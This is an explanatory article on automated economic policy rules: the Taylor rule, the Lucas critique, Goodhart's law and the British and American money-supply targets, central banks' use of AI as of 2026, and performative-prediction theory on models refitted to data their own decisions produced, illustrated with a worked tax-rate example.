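# Automated economic policy rules that change the behaviour they were fitted to

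## What is an automated policy rule, and who uses one today?

An automated policy rule is a formula or procedure that turns economic data into a policy decision, such as an interest rate, a tax rate or a benefit payment, without anyone making a new decision each time. Governments have used simple ones for decades. Economists have long argued over whether central banks, which manage a country's money and set its short-term interest rates, should commit to such rules. Progress in artificial intelligence has reopened that argument.

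Unemployment insurance is a familiar example of an automated policy rule. When a factory closes, its workers file claims and the state pays them according to a schedule already in law. The money lets the workers go on paying rent and buying groceries, so local shops lay off fewer people than they otherwise would. Next month's unemployment figure therefore depends partly on the payments that this month's unemployment triggered. Economists call this an automatic stabiliser, meaning a tax or spending programme that cushions a downturn without a new decision. Income tax has a similar effect, since people who earn less owe less.

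People can also plan around the schedule. A worker who can count on the benefit may save less beforehand or hold out longer for a good job, and an employer may find it easier to order a temporary layoff. Whatever their size, these reactions don't appear in data from before the schedule existed.

A policy rule is a stated formula or procedure that turns economic data into a policy decision. Its opposite is discretion, under which officials choose whatever policy looks best each time and make no binding promise about later choices. The economist John Taylor drew a similar distinction in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice* (1993). He described a rule as a plan for responding to events that stays in place for years, ideally for several business cycles, because people cannot rely on a plan that keeps changing. He counted automatic stabilisers and fixed exchange rates as rules.

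Expectations are the forecasts of prices, incomes and policy that people and firms act on when they sign a wage contract or take out a loan. A rule can change behaviour through expectations before it has been applied.

The other two terms describe how a designer predicts what a rule will do. Suppose a finance ministry finds that in past recessions households spent 80 cents of every extra benefit dollar within three months. That is a reduced-form relationship, a statistical pattern in past data that doesn't account for the choices that produced it. It may forecast well as long as households keep choosing for the same reasons. But if the old payments were surprises from emergency votes and a new law promises them in advance, households may enter the next recession with less savings, and the 80 cents may become 95. A structural model starts from what the household wants, can afford and knows,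 all of which the modeller assumes will stay the same when policy changes, and uses these to work out spending under the new law. Those assumptions have to be right, and past data often cannot settle whether they are. The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is the claim that reduced-form relationships shift when policy changes because people's decisions depend on the policy rule.

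### The Taylor rule

Taylor's 1993 paper contains the best-known policy rule in economics. The Taylor rule sets a short-term interest rate from two numbers:

i = 2 + p + 0.5(p − 2) + 0.5y

Here i is the interest rate in percent (for the United States, the federal funds rate, at which banks lend to one another overnight), p is inflation over the past four quarters, and y is the output gap. The output gap is the percentage difference between what an economy produces and what it can produce without adding to inflation. Nobody can observe it directly, so Taylor used how far real output was from a trend that grew 2.2% a year.

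With inflation at 4% and output 1% above potential, the formula gives 2 + 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 7.5%. With inflation at its 2% target and no output gap, it gives 4%. Each extra point of inflation raises the rate by 1.5 points, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after adjusting for inflation. The rate exceeds inflation by 3.5 points in the first example and 2 points in the second.

That subtraction uses last year's inflation as what Taylor called a proxy for expected inflation, because a borrower cares about inflation over the life of the loan. Suppose people come to trust the rule and expect inflation to fall from 4% back to 2%. The same 7.5% interest rate is now 5.5 points above the inflation they expect. Policy is two points tighter than the rule's designer intended, though the formula and the data are unchanged. Anyone who had measured the effect of interest rates in years when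 people did not trust the central bank would misjudge how strong that effect is once they do.

Taylor chose round coefficients partly because they are easy to discuss, but the formula tracked the actual federal funds rate closely from 1987 to 1992. The main exception was in 1987, when the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, eased policy after the October stock-market crash. Because the Fed was not following the formula, the close fit describes how its rate-setting committee behaved in those years and doesn't show how the economy would behave if the formula set the rate.

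The constants can also go out of date. The leading 2 stands for the natural rate, or R*, which is the after-inflation interest rate that keeps an economy in balance. Lane (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's Executive Board, gave reasons in the speech *AI and monetary policy* why the spread of AI might push that rate up (a surge of investment, and households spending future gains early) or hold it down (people saving more because they fear for their jobs), and concluded that the net effect was uncertain. If the true figure were 3, the worked example should give 8.5%, but a fixed formula would keep giving 7.5% until somebody rewrote it.

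Taylor did not want anyone to apply his own rule mechanically. He argued that officials must look at several price indices, surveys and futures markets to tell a lasting rise in prices from a passing one. They also need forecasts of productivity and the labour force to estimate potential output, and some events, like the 1987 crash, fall outside any simple formula. Operating a rule takes judgment, he wrote, and "cannot be done by computer". His objection about data is weaker today because software can take in far more price series and surveys than a committee can, but the one about unprecedented events has weakened much less.

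### Fixed, refitted and learned rules

Milton Friedman, the economist most closely associated with controlling the money supply, wanted what Taylor ruled out. In an interview published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he said he had for many years been "in favor of replacing the Fed with a computer" that would print a specified number of dollars each year. In one of his last interviews, quoted in Mankiw's blog post *Mac or PC?* (2007), he said the computer would make the quantity of money grow at a constant rate of something like 3% to 5% a year. By money he meant M2, a broad measure that includes cash and most ordinary bank deposits. If M2 stood at $20 trillion, a 4% setting would add $800 billion over the year, whether the economy was booming or in a slump.

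Friedman conceded that a wise and talented manager would sometimes do better than the fixed rate, but he thought this would be rare. According to another Cato Institute text, a fixed money rule would have reduced the Fed to a modest accounting agency with little prestige, so the people who would have had to adopt the rule stood to lose from it.

Friedman's computer and the Taylor rule use different amounts of data, but both are fixed formulas. A person wrote down how each one responds, and that response stays the same until a person changes it.

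A refitted formula keeps the same form, but staff or a program re-estimate its coefficients as new data arrive. Suppose a refit raised the weight on excess inflation in the Taylor rule from 0.5 to 0.8. Inflation of 4% and an output gap of 1% would then give an interest rate of 8.1% instead of 7.5%. Refitting can correct an outdated constant, but unlike a fixed formula, a refitted one is estimated partly on data from an economy where its previous version was already in use.

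The designers of a learning system choose an objective instead of writing the formula themselves. The objective might be to keep inflation near 2% and output near potential. They give the system past data or a simulated economy to practise on, and it tries out responses, receives a score, and adjusts until the score stops improving. The result may be a neural network with thousands of internal numbers and no short formula that could be published.

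The degree of automation changes what the public can know about a rule, and so how it can adapt. Under a fixed Taylor rule, a mortgage lender can compute the next interest rate from two published figures. If staff refit the formula, the lender must also guess what the next refit will do. With a learning system, the lender may have little information beyond the record of past decisions, though a trading firm can fit a model to that record.

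How a rule's formula was produced doesn't determine who makes the final decision. A committee can consult a neural network and ignore its output, while a statute can make a two-line schedule legally binding, as it does with unemployment benefits. The Fed lists several rules on its website as benchmarks, which the economists Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland have reviewed, but its committee can depart from all of them. According to Clerc, in *John Taylor and the Revival of the Rules-versus-Discretion Debate*, Taylor and others signed a statement in 2016 backing legislation that would have required the Fed to choose a rule and justify any deviation from it.

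### What central banks use in late 2026

Central banks now use AI widely in the work that leads up to a decision. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, gave examples in its October 2025 report to the G20 governments, *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes*. They come from official statistics, economic analysis for monetary policy, oversight of payment systems and financial supervision. Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, describes how the European Central Bank uses AI to help collect and clean data, and machine-learning tools to forecast inflation and assess inflation risks in real time.

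Central banks vary a good deal in how deeply they use AI. A BIS committee wrote in April 2025 that many were still in the initial phase of adoption. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026), economics departments rated AI's impact on their work at three out of five on average, nearly 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024. In a survey by the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, however, more than 60% of the central banks that responded said AI did not yet support their core operations. finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks*, which reported the results, quoted one participant as insisting that "decisions must remain with people". The two findings are compatible, because an economist who drafts code with a chatbot feels the impact of AI while the bank's core operations run as before.

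The Fed has gone further than most in public. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, who took office in 2026, has told associates that he had earlier built two bots named "Milton" and "Tobin", loaded them with the collected works of Friedman and the economist James Tobin, and asked them current economic questions. Axios' *How Kevin Warsh is rewiring the Fed*, which reported this in August, also described dozens of Fed employees experimenting with generative AI in a closed test environment. Warsh hopes that live information from retailers, banks and other companies will eventually guide the Fed better than government surveys, which arrive late and are revised. But companies control their own figures and may come to care what the Fed does with them.

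On 9 July 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) named the leaders of five task forces, on communications, the balance sheet, data, productivity and jobs, and inflation frameworks. The economists Raj Chetty and Kevin Murphy and the former Walmart chief executive Doug McMillon lead the data group. Warsh says in the Federal Reserve's *Data Sources* (2026) that its purpose is to give policymakers "more accurate, relevant, contemporaneous, and, perhaps most important, actionable information". The productivity group studies what AI does to the economy. The inflation group includes Thomas Sargent, a Nobel laureate who did much to bring rational expectations into economics. Rational expectations is the assumption that people forecast as well as the available information allows, including what they know about the policy rule.

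None of the five groups can set interest rates. They report to the Federal Open Market Committee, the officials who vote on them. Warsh hoped for recommendations by the end of the year, and the most consequential would probably need his colleagues' approval, according to Reuters' *Fed's Warsh taps broad group of Fed outsiders to oversee review* (2026). The committee has kept deciding rates in the usual way. By the start of October it had raised them despite President Trump's loud opposition, the economist Adam Posen said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Central Banks in a Bind*.

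Sebastian Mallaby, a co-host of that podcast, wants to go much further. On 26 November he argued in The New York Times that "the time for an algorithmic Fed has come" and proposed calling the system Milton. Fitzgerald (2026), who has campaigned for the idea for nearly two decades, quoted the line with delight in *The Bots Are Coming for the Federal Reserve*. No central bank or finance ministry is known to have given an AI system authority over a main policy instrument, though a small agency could hand over a minor one without attracting much notice. The rules that now act without a human vote are mostly fixed formulas in tax and benefit law, along with the software that sets interest rates in some cryptocurrency lending systems.

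The line between advising and deciding is also blurry. Mustacchi points out that a forecast can influence a committee without any legal authority by affecting which risks the members take seriously. If a committee nearly always follows its model, a bond trader can treat the model as the rule.

Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Fed's annual Jackson Hole symposium, warned that AI agents may come to predict people far better than people can predict the agents, which would put central banks at a strategic disadvantage in dealing with markets. He recommended simpler and more robust central bank rules. But learning systems are attractive because they can find responses too complicated for a person to write down.

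The designer of any of these rules has to predict what people will do once they have learned it, using only data from a time when there was no rule or an earlier one. For example, lenders who can compute the next interest rate will reprice their loans on the day the inflation figure comes out, weeks before the central bank meets, so the delay between rate changes and borrowing that the designer measured in the old data will disappear.

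## Why does a pattern found under one policy fail under another?

A pattern found under one policy fails under another when the people whose behaviour produced it adjust to the new policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas used this argument, known as the Lucas critique, against the large statistical models that governments were using to compare policies. He argued that such models might forecast the next few quarters very well and still provide no useful information about what a different policy would do.

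Lucas gave much of the credit to earlier economists. In 1944, Trygve Haavelmo had explained the general problem using the example of a car. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can measure precisely how its speed depends on the position of the accelerator. Those measurements are good enough for holding a given speed on that road, but they don't explain how the engine works, and they become wrong as soon as some working part changes. Haavelmo said that a relation like this has little autonomy, meaning that it holds only while many other things stay the same. The laws of friction have far more autonomy, because they describe one part of the car whatever happens to the rest.

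Jacob Marschak asked in 1953 how anyone could predict the effect of a tax that no government had ever tried. *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999) explains his answer. To illustrate, suppose buyers want 110 − 4 × (the price they pay) units of a good, and sellers supply 6 × (the price they receive). Without a tax, the price is 11 and 66 units are sold. Under a 25% tax, sellers receive 10, buyers pay 12.50, and sales fall to 60. This forecast requires no past data on taxes, only separate estimates of how buyers and sellers respond to ordinary price changes, and the assumption that buyers treat a price rise due to tax like any other.

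The method works because buyers have met higher prices before. Heckman points out that it fails when a policy introduces something with no counterpart in the past, such as a tax rate that changes at random in a country where taxes had been predictable. Lucas considered people who plan ahead, whose actions today depend partly on the policies they expect in the future.

### The Phillips curve

His most important example was the Phillips curve, the link between inflation and unemployment. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a study of almost a century of British data in which wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Economists soon built similar equations into their forecasting models, and many took them to mean that a government could get permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps objected that only unexpected inflation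 lowers unemployment. A firm that sees its own price rise, and doesn't yet know that all prices are rising, will hire more workers to meet what looks like extra demand. It has no reason to do so if it expected the general rise.

A simple version of their view is

u − u* = −(p − pe)/a

where u is the unemployment rate, p is inflation and pe is the inflation people expected. The symbol u* stands for the unemployment rate when inflation is exactly as expected. The number a is how many points of surprise inflation it takes to lower unemployment by one point.

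Now suppose that inflation follows

p(t) = r p(t−1) + shock

so that a fraction r of last year's inflation carries over into this year. This r largely reflects policy. A central bank that acts quickly against every burst of inflation keeps r low, while one that lets inflation run brings it close to 1. If people have rational expectations and know r, their best forecast is pe = r p(t−1). Putting that into the first equation gives

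u(t) − u* = −(1/a) p(t) + (r/a) p(t−1)

A regression, or statistical fit, of unemployment on this year's and last year's inflation will match the data well. With a = 1 and r = 0.2, the coefficients are −1 on this year's inflation and +0.2 on last year's. The 0.2 is r, a feature of the old policy, so an economist who overlooks expectations would be wrong to add the coefficients and conclude that each point of lasting inflation lowers unemployment by 0.8 points.

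Suppose u* is 5% and a government moves from zero inflation to a steady 3% based on this regression. The table leaves out random shocks.

| Stage | Inflation | Inflation people expect | Actual unemployment | Forecast from the old regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| First year | 3% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Second year, old habits persist | 3% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
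| People learn that inflation lasts (r = 1) | 3% | 3% | 5% | 2.6% |
| Government returns to zero inflation | 0% | 3% | 8% | 5.6% |

For two years the forecast is exactly right, and the government has good reason to think the policy is working. The gain lasts only as long as people keep underestimating inflation by 2.4 points a year. Once they learn that the higher inflation is lasting, the gain disappears, and getting rid of the inflation then takes a year of 8% unemployment. Lucas thought something like the early rows was happening as he wrote. He observed that the Phillips curves in the forecasting models had roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation then under way but had missed the unfavourable shift that followed.

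Lucas argued that people react to some policies immediately, while some of his contemporaries hoped that people would adapt slowly enough for the old equations to guide policy for at least a few quarters. When a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, households see that their long-run income has barely changed and keep spending much as before, so the share of after-tax income they spend jumps at once.

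In Lucas's own model of the Phillips curve, even *a*, the effect of surprise inflation on output, depends on policy. A seller who sees her price rise has to guess how much of the rise is specific to her product. Her best guess is the fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the average and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two are equal, she treats half of any surprise as real demand. If erratic policy makes σ² nine times as large as τ², she treats only a tenth as real demand, and surprise inflation has a fifth of its former effect on what she produces. So a modeller who corrected for expected inflation but kept *a* fixed would still be wrong under a more erratic policy.

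People's reactions can also make a policy stronger than the old data suggest. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much an investment tax credit raises business investment, treating each change in the credit as permanent. Governments mostly wanted the credit as a temporary boost in recessions, and a firm that expects a credit to expire has a reason to hurry its purchases. Lucas calculated the effect of a credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one. Switching it on raised the amount of capital firms wanted about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-change assumption implied. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and said that more realistic delays would probably lower the ratio somewhat.

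### Why more data from the old policy does not help

The regression in the Phillips example has no statistical flaw. With a million years of data from the old policy, the estimates would settle on −1 and 0.2 with almost no uncertainty. A neural network trained on the same data would arrive at the same function, because that is how unemployment varied with current and past inflation while r was 0.2. The forecast for the new policy would be just as wrong, and the modeller would be more confident in it.

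Two different economies could have produced identical data. In one, people forecast inflation using r. In the other, higher inflation lowers unemployment in the same year, and unemployment rises part of the way back the next year, perhaps because of fixed contract dates. This happens whatever the central bank does, so the trade-off of 0.8 is real and permanent. A modeller could notice that the lagged coefficient matches the persistence of inflation, which can be measured separately, using only the inflation series. That would be a reason to favour expectations as the explanation, though with only one policy on record the match could be a coincidence.

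Data from a period or a country with a different policy would help to show whether expectations or contract dates are responsible for the lagged coefficient. With an inflation persistence of 0.7, the coefficient should be about 0.7 if expectations are responsible and should stay at 0.2 if contract dates are. A flexible model can use this evidence only if its inputs identify which policy was in force. Pooling the two periods without that information produces a blend that describes neither. Even with the right inputs, predicting what happens at r = 1 from data at 0.2 and 0.7 is an extrapolation that relies on some theory of how people forecast.

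Lucas wrote the general version as a change to one symbol. The standard models had the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, shock)

where y is the state of the economy, x is the policy setting, and θ is the set of numbers the modeller estimates. Modellers held θ fixed and tried out different values of x. Lucas replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the policy rule, so the task became learning how θ varies with λ. In the Phillips example λ is r, and θ is the pair of coefficients. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* describes a way to repair existing models along these lines. The modeller keeps the model but makes the forecasts of the people in it agree with the policy under test. The paper does this for two models in use around the Federal Reserve, with constant money growth as the policy.

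A government can create variation in some policies itself by paying a benefit in some villages and not others, as Mexico did with its PROGRESA cash transfers. Todd and Wolpin (2020) explain in *The Best of Both Worlds* that such a trial usually tests only one design, so they favour combining it with a structural model. A researcher can fit the model to the villages without the benefit, use it to forecast behaviour in the villages that receive it, and trust it with untried designs only if the forecast is close. A central bank cannot apply different interest-rate rules to different parts of a country, so evidence on monetary policy has to come mainly from history and other countries.

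People also have to know about the change. Lucas argued that if officials alter policy through a series of decisions with no announced pattern, the public will learn of it only gradually, perhaps seeing it at first as noise, and nobody can forecast the response. If officials announce and explain a new rule, outsiders and the public can forecast from the same information. He said this didn't prove rules superior to discretion, only that economists can compare the effects of rules. His reasoning favours a published formula over a learning system, at least for prediction.

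Structural models are a difficult remedy. Heckman concluded that two decades of work after Lucas had produced few stable structural parameters from economic data, and that many economists didn't believe the estimates. He also noted that an outside shock, as well as a change of policy, can make an equation that omits expectations drift, and he found mixed evidence that policy had caused the drift.

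### Goodhart's law and the money-supply targets

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, came to a related idea from his work on the money supply. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once officials put pressure on it "for control purposes". According to *goodharts law (2018)*, he meant this as a humorous, throwaway line. People have since stretched Goodhart's law well beyond that statement (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The popular wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

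The regularity Goodhart had in mind linked the amount of money people hold to their incomes and to interest rates. If that link is stable, a central bank that controls the quantity of money also controls total spending, and with it inflation. In 1972 a Bank of England paper concluded that its money demand equations were accurate enough to guide policy. But in 1971 the authorities had removed limits on bank lending and encouraged banks to compete for deposits. In 1974 Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* reported a sudden shift in some of the same equations.

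Britain adopted published money targets anyway, in 1976. The main target soon became sterling M3, which counts cash plus the sterling bank deposits of British residents. In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government made it the centrepiece of a multi-year plan to bring down inflation. The first target range under the plan was 7% to 11%, and sterling M3 grew by well over 15%. Inflation still fell steeply over the next three years.

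Part of that overshoot came from an earlier attempt at control. For much of the late 1970s the Bank had run a scheme known as the corset, which penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. A bank could avoid the penalty by guaranteeing a company's short-term IOU and letting an investor buy it, instead of taking in a deposit and making a loan. The company got its money, and the investor held something almost as safe as a deposit, but sterling M3 did not include it. When the scheme ended in mid-1980, lending moved back onto the banks' books and sterling M3 jumped, although the level of borrowing had changed much less.

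In 1983 the Bank of England's *Setting monetary objectives* assessed what remained of value in the experiment. Two years later sterling M3 was again above its range, but the government declined to tighten policy. A ministerial answer recorded by the UK Parliament explained that other indicators did not justify tightening. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) called the next target ludicrously loose and joked that sterling M3 would become reliable again because everyone would ignore the target. In the Bank of England's *Financial change and broad money* (1986), a lecture that October, the Governor said the link between broad money and incomes had changed since 1980. Inflation was then around 3%, though he attributed part of the recent fall to weak commodity prices. The government dropped the sterling M3 target the following year.

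The US Federal Reserve's main target was M1, which covers cash and checking accounts. For decades total spending had grown about 3 percentage points a year faster than M1, so 4% M1 growth went with about 7% spending growth. High interest rates then made it expensive to hold accounts that paid no interest, and from 1981 banks across the country could offer interest-bearing checking accounts. Households moved savings into them, and M1 no longer measured mainly money about to be spent. In 1986 M1 grew by about 15% while spending grew by roughly 5%. A central bank holding strictly to an M1 target would have tightened policy sharply, even though inflation was already low. The Fed set no M1 target for 1987.

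Canada had a similar experience, and Goodhart credits Gerald Bouey, the governor of its central bank, with the line "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures officials had chosen to target. That is suggestive, but some of it would probably have happened without any pressure from targeting, because officials tend to choose the measure that has fitted best, and a measure chosen for an unusually good past fit will usually do worse afterwards. Deregulation and the oil shock of 1973–74 were also disturbing the relationships.

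Mark Taylor (not the Taylor of the interest-rate rule), in *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, found evidence that the underlying demand for broad money had remained stable. His equation for sterling M3 showed no break after the 1971 reforms once he added the interest rate on the new high-interest chequing accounts. It also forecast well for the 20 quarters from 1981 to 1985, which he had left out when fitting it. In Haavelmo's terms, this relation had more autonomy than the one officials relied on. But the officials who set the 1980 target could not have used the equation, because banks had not yet introduced the accounts whose interest rate it included.

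### How the two ideas differ

The Lucas critique concerns what people expect a policy rule to do. In the Phillips example, the inflation figure measures prices as accurately at the end as at the beginning, but firms and workers forecast it differently. Goodhart's law concerns a measure that officials use as a target or a lever. A bank avoiding the corset was responding to a penalty it already faced and didn't have to forecast anything. As a result of this avoidance, a given amount of sterling M3 no longer went with the same amount of borrowing and spending.

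One episode can involve both problems, since a bank that expects a new limit next year may rearrange its business now. But the remedies are different. A better model of expectations would not have shown the Bank of England how much lending had moved outside sterling M3, and a perfect measure of inflation would not have solved the problem for the government in the table. Publishing the formula can help with one problem and worsen the other. If a central bank announces that its interest rate depends on bank deposits, lenders and borrowers can all forecast from the same rule, which is what Lucas wanted. But every bank also learns which figure matters, and banks can move their deposits much more easily than they can change consumer prices.

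## What happens when a system keeps refitting to data its own rule produced?

When an old pattern fails under a new policy, as Lucas argued it would, the natural response is to fit the pattern again on newer data. An automated system can easily do that every month. But the newer data already reflect people's reactions to the system's last decision, and each refitted rule changes their behaviour again. This loop may settle down or swing back and forth indefinitely. Even if it settles, the final rule can be worse than one the system has already tried.

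### A tax rate that follows its own base

Suppose a system chooses a tax rate t to make the following score as large as possible:

score = tB − 100t²

B is the tax base, meaning the amount of activity the tax falls on. The first term is revenue, and the second stands for the harm that high rates do. The system assumes that B will stay where it was last time, in which case the best rate is B/200. But people shrink the base as the rate rises:

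B = 100 − bt

The number b measures how strongly they react. Let b be 100, so that each percentage point of tax reduces the base by one unit, and let the system start at a tax rate of zero.

| Tax rate | Score the system forecast | Tax base that followed | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (start) | – | 100 | 0 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| 25% | 6.3 | 75 | 12.5 |
| 37.5% | 14.1 | 62.5 | 9.4 |
| 31.25% | 9.8 | 68.8 | 11.7 |
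| 33.3% (settled) | 11.1 | 66.7 | 11.1 |

Each refit overshoots the final rate and halves the distance to it, so ten refits bring the rate within a twentieth of a point of 33.3%. From then on the forecast matches the outcome, and an auditor who checked only forecast errors would find nothing wrong. Yet a rate of 25% gives a higher score, 12.5. The system reached 25% on its second refit but moved away because its formula, holding the base at 75, predicted a score of 14.1 at 37.5%.

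At 33.3%, one more point of tax on an unchanged base would add about 0.67 to both revenue and harm, so the system keeps the rate there. Its calculation leaves out the activity that would return if the rate fell. A designer who knew b would replace B with 100 − 100t, making the score 100t − 200t², and would choose 25%.

With b = 250, the same refitting never settles. The first refit again sets the tax rate at 50%, which wipes out the base. The next sets it at 0%, the base returns to 100, and the system goes back to 50%. It alternates between the two rates with an average score of −12.5, while never taxing would score 0. Refitting at a rate of 22.2% would still give 22.2%, but a system that started at 22% would move to 22.5%, then 21.9%, then 22.7%, a little further from 22.2% each time.

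### Stable and optimal models

For almost a century, economists have written about forecasts that change what they forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a general theory for machine learning. A prediction is performative when using the model changes the data it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank judges an applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. That prediction is self-fulfilling, whereas the tax example is self-negating, because a high tax rate shrinks the base that justified it. These effects can occur without anyone trying to manipulate the system. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a navigation app whose recommended route jams because drivers take it.

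The theory centres on the distribution map, D(θ), which is the distribution of data that appears once a model with settings θ is in use. In the tax example, θ is the rate and D(θ) is the base, 100 − bt. A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly the model does on a data point z. The tax system's loss is the negative of its score.

Two kinds of model then count as solutions:

- A model θ* is performatively stable if no other θ has a lower average loss on data from D(θ*). Refitting leaves it unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data its own use produces.
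- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss when each candidate θ faces data from its own D(θ).

In the tax example, 33.3% is stable and 25% is optimal. To check that a model is stable, a designer needs only the data produced by using it. Checking that it is optimal is much harder, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, because the designer has to compare it with every alternative on the data each alternative would have produced.

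Perdomo and colleagues proved that refitting converges to a single stable model if

ρ = Lβ/γ < 1

L is the most that the data can move when θ changes by one unit. This movement is the earth mover's distance between the old and new distributions, which is the least work needed to reshape one into the other. The slope of the loss shifts by at most β for each unit the data move, and γ is how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ. For the tax system, L is b, β is 1 and γ is 200, so ρ is b/200. In the first case ρ is 0.5 and refitting converges, while in the second ρ is 1.25 and it doesn't.

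Without curvature in the loss, refitting may never settle, however weakly the outcome reacts to the model's choice. In one of the paper's counterexamples, a model chooses a number between −1 and 1, the outcome is a small fraction of that number, and the loss is proportional to the product of the two. For a fixed outcome, this loss is a straight line in the model's choice, so the best response is −1 to any positive outcome and 1 to any negative outcome. Refitting therefore flips between −1 and 1 forever. The tax system avoids this because the 100t² term penalises large moves.

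Refitting can also fail because a small change in the forecast can cause a jump in the response. Suppose a ministry sends emergency aid to every region that its model expects to fall into recession, and the aid always works. When the model forecasts a recession, the aid prevents it, and the refitted model forecasts none. The ministry then withholds the aid and the recession arrives, so no forecast is stable. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that such jumps are common, because officials often act when a prediction crosses a cutoff. For example, public schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at that threshold.

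When reactions are weak, a stable model is also close to an optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues showed that they differ by at most 2KL/γ, where K is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. For the tax system K is at most 1, since the rate cannot exceed 100%. With b = 10 the guarantee is 10 percentage points, and the true gap is about 2 (47.6% against 45.5%). With b = 100 the guarantee is 100 points, which is too loose to be useful, although the true gap is only 8.

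All of this assumes the economy has no memory, so a 25% tax produces the same base whether the previous rate was 0% or 50%. But a factory that left when the rate was 50% may not come back when it falls to 25%. Researchers have extended the theory to reactions that depend on past models, but the simple convergence condition above is for the version without memory.

### What to do when reactions are strong

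A designer who can measure the reaction does not have to wait for the loop to settle. In the tax example, the first refit raised the rate by 50 points and the second lowered it by 25. The ratio, −0.5, equals −b/200, so b must be 100. The designer can then go straight to 33.3%, where refitting would settle, or to 25% if the rule accounts for the reaction. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proved a general version for reactions proportional to the model's own output. The calculation works only if nothing else changes between refits. If a recession had cut the untaxed base from 100 to 90 between the two refits, the calculation would have given b = 120 instead of 100.

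Hardt also showed that refitting can converge however strong the reaction is, if the designer adds a large enough penalty on big outputs and the data contain some component that the model doesn't influence. In the case of b = 250, raising the harm term from 100t² to 150t² makes the best rate B/300. Each refit then multiplies the distance to the settling point by 0.83 instead of 1.25, and the rate settles at 18.2%. That rate scores 6.6 on the original measure, compared with 4.9 at the old stable rate and 7.1 at the optimum of 14.3%. Here the penalty moves the rate toward the optimum, but if a higher rate enlarged the base, the penalty would move it away.

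Using older data also helps. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that refitting on data from several past versions of the model converges for a wider class of problems than refitting on the latest version alone. If the tax system with b = 250 uses the average of the last two bases, the rate goes from 50% to 25%, 9.4%, 28.5% and 26.3%, and gradually approaches 22.2%.

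These remedies look easy partly because the example has one tax rate. A real tax code has hundreds of settings, and changing one moves the base for others. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that once ρ passes 1, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class that also contains finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Nobody knows a fast method for any of these hardest problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The result holds even when the loss is quadratic and the reactions are linear, as in the tax example. Without limits on the settings, linear reactions would give a set of linear equations, which a computer solves easily. Limits such as a minimum rate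 of zero make the problem hard because the method must work out which of many settings sit at their limits.

Refitting works when ρ is just below 1, though slowly, and efficient methods also exist for ρ very slightly above 1. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that beyond this, any method based on refitting may need a number of refits that grows exponentially with the number of settings. They also warn against raising the penalty until ρ falls below 1, since this can remove the stable models the designer was looking for.

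Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the system draw a model at random from a set each time it acts, instead of always using the same one. They call the set stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the set produced. In the recession example, the ministry's model could forecast a 49% chance of recession half the time and 51% the other half, with aid going out whenever the forecast is above 50%. Recessions then happen half the time. The average squared error is 0.2601, while the best single forecast for those data, 50%, would have had an error of 0.25. The set is therefore stable to within about 0.01, although no single stable forecast exists.

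Their theorem covers any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss over time becomes no worse than that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. Standard methods such as gradient descent qualify when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). If the system keeps every model the algorithm produced and picks among them at random, the mixture is stable however people react. This explains why ordinary continual learning often avoids runaway loops. But the comparison with the best fixed model takes the data as given, so a stable mixture can still be far from the optimum, as 33.3% was. Random selection also suits a lender, which can score different applicants with different models, better than a central bank, which would have to set the whole country's interest rate at random.

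Each trial of a new model also takes time. In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduced the number of models a designer must put into use to roughly d log(1/ε), where d is the number of settings and ε is the error the designer will accept. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.01% doubles that number, whereas the earlier approach needed at least a hundred times as many models for the same cut. They proved that no method can do much better in the worst case. If ρ is at most 1, the designer can also replace the mixture with its average, which is a single model.

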